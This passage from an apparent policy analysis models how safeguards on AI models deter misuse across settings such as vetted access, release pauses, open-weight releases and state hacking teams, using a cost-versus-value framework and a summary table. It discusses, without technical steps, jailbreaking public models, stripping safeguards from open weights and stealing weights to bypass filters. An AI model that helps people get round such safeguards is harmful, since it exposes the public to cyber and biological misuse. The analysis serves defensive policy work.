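An attacker could also steal an approved user's access. Under Defense Access, organisations must replace their API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment therefore works for three and a half days on average, which makes it less valuable to a thief. From December 15, Defense Access will no longer accept API keys. Anthropic also requires separate approval before an organisation uses its access to serve customers, and it doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model.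 Without these restrictions, an approved company could give its customers a way around the model's usual safeguards, as a jailbreak seller does.

An attacker rejected by vetting can turn to the public models, so vetting protects the public only as well as the filters on those models do. On a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 scores 89.6%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scores 81.3% without its safeguards. On a protein design test, the scores are 85.1% and 82.6%. An attacker who can jailbreak Opus 5.5 therefore gets a model only slightly less capable than Mythos 5.2, and one who can jailbreak Fable 5.2 gets the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2.

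In biology, the right baseline for a novice may be no AI help. AISI found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. A novice who can't get into a vetted programme or past a public model's filters loses that advantage.

Stricter entry checks should reduce both attempts and successes on the restricted model (high confidence) and send some attackers to public models. The prediction would reverse if approved users widely shared or lost control of their access, because unchecked people could then use the model with its looser filters. The method can't predict the effect on a dishonest employee of an approved organisation, because the developer rarely knows what success would be worth to that person or what else they could use at work.

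Honest applicants bear part of the burden. A two-day review is quick, but it is too slow for a company that has just discovered a break-in. Hugging Face finished analysing its intrusion within hours, so a security team needs to be approved before an attack happens. The model may still mistakenly refuse some requests from approved users.

### Anthropic's pause on new releases

A developer can restrict access further by not releasing a model to the public at all. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development. Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Johnson quotes him as writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve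 its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers didn't yet meet the standard it thinks more capable models need.

The essay also announced a separate delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The delay affects a model that doesn't exist yet, while the pause on general release affects new models that Anthropic would otherwise have offered to the public. Neither removes the models that people can already use, so attacks on those can continue.

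The case for such a pause rests on the ratio of V, the value of success, to C, its average cost. Suppose a criminal group would gain $9,000 from the current model's help but a jailbreak costs $10,000, so the group doesn't attack. It would attack if the developer kept the same filters and released a model whose help is worth $20,000, but not if the developer first improved the filters until a jailbreak cost $25,000. A pause therefore has a lasting effect only if the filters improve enough to match the value that the new model adds for attackers.

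While a developer pauses a release, the public can't attack the model. But if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, attackers will use that one, and the pause will mainly delay access for honest customers.

### An open-weight release

When people run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot close their accounts or filter their requests. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which lowers the chance that a plain request succeeds. A company that hosts the model for others can add filters and bans, which puts its customers in much the same position as users of the paid interface above.

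Better refusal training will stop more of the casual users who run the model as its developer released it, but determined users can download a copy whose safeguards someone else has already removed. If the developer raised the cost of removing them from $1,000 to $100,000, and 10,000 people used the same modified copy, the cost per person would rise from 10 cents to $10. Only one person or company has to pay the full amount, and that payer may have no harmful aim. It could be a business that wants fewer refusals, for example.

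The deterrence threshold therefore depends on the most motivated person able to do the work, rather than on a typical attacker. If success is worth the effort of removing the safeguard to that person, the safeguard delays misuse but doesn't prevent it. The public bears the harm for as long as the copies without safeguards are useful.

The developer's most important decision comes before release, when it can still judge how useful the model would be to an attacker. Using data up to late 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A developer can therefore look at how people misuse today's closed models to see what misuse an open release might soon allow without any monitoring.

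The method predicts, with medium confidence, that making safeguards harder to remove should reduce successes among casual users and change little for determined users. Few people will leave for another model, since attackers on other models tend to move to this kind of model. The prediction for determined users would reverse if everyone had to repeat the removal, or if removing the safeguards badly damaged the model's abilities. The method cannot predict the total number of attempts, because private copies send no logs and nobody knows how many users they have or what those users want.

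### A well-funded state attacker

A cost of a few thousand dollars per jailbreak is unlikely to stop a government's hacking team. The team can buy accounts, hire specialists and keep working after a ban, and its government won't prosecute it. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so it is safest to assume such a team can usually succeed. FAR.AI's cost estimates don't set a limit here, because they leave out the adaptive attacks a capable team would use.

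Suppose success is worth $10 million to the team and costs $100,000 on average. With the exponential success function, the team does best by budgeting about $460,000, which gives it a 99% chance of success. If stronger filters double the average cost, the team does best by raising its budget to about $780,000, and it still succeeds 98% of the time. A team that couldn't raise its budget would succeed 90% of the time. Even then, the stronger filters would prevent few attacks, but they would use up time that the team could have spent on other targets.

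Detection may deter a state team more than filters do, because the team cares about secrecy. A developer that identifies an operation can warn its targets and publish what it found. If each further attempt makes exposure more likely, the expected penalty grows with effort, which gives the team a reason to stop early.

The team may also have alternatives that ordinary criminals lack. It could use its own country's models, which may be nearly as good. It could also try to steal the weights of a closed model, which would give it the same help without filters or monitoring, so no capability gap would keep it from switching. If theft would cost $5 million, raising the cost of a jailbreak from $6 million to $10 million achieves nothing against this attacker. The security of the weights therefore limits how much misuse filters can do. Rojas quotes Amodei citing better security for model weights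 as one reason for delaying pretraining.

A stronger filter will probably make a state team try harder and succeed slightly less often. Confidence in this prediction is low because V may depend on political aims with no market price. The team would instead try less hard if it expected that further attempts would expose it. Predicting displacement requires knowing which models the state already has and whether it could steal others. The harm falls mainly on other governments, companies and their citizens, so the developer's own losses are a poor guide to how much protection is worth buying.

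### The six settings compared

| Setting and added safeguard | Attempts | Successes | Displacement | Confidence | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot: moderate filter | More | Fewer | Some, to other free models | Medium | A filter strong enough to make most attempts pointless |
| Paid interface: filter and account closures | Far fewer | Far fewer | To free chatbots and competitors | Medium | Cheap replacement accounts |
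| Agent: filter on each action | More | Slightly fewer | Blocked steps, to open-weight models | Low | Ending the whole job after one block |
| Vetted access: stricter entry checks | Fewer | Fewer | To public models | High | Approved users sharing or losing control of access |
| Open-weight release: safeguards harder to remove | Unknown | Fewer among casual users | Little | Medium | Each user having to repeat the removal |
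| State attacker: stronger filter | More | Slightly fewer | Unknown | Low | Further attempts risking exposure |
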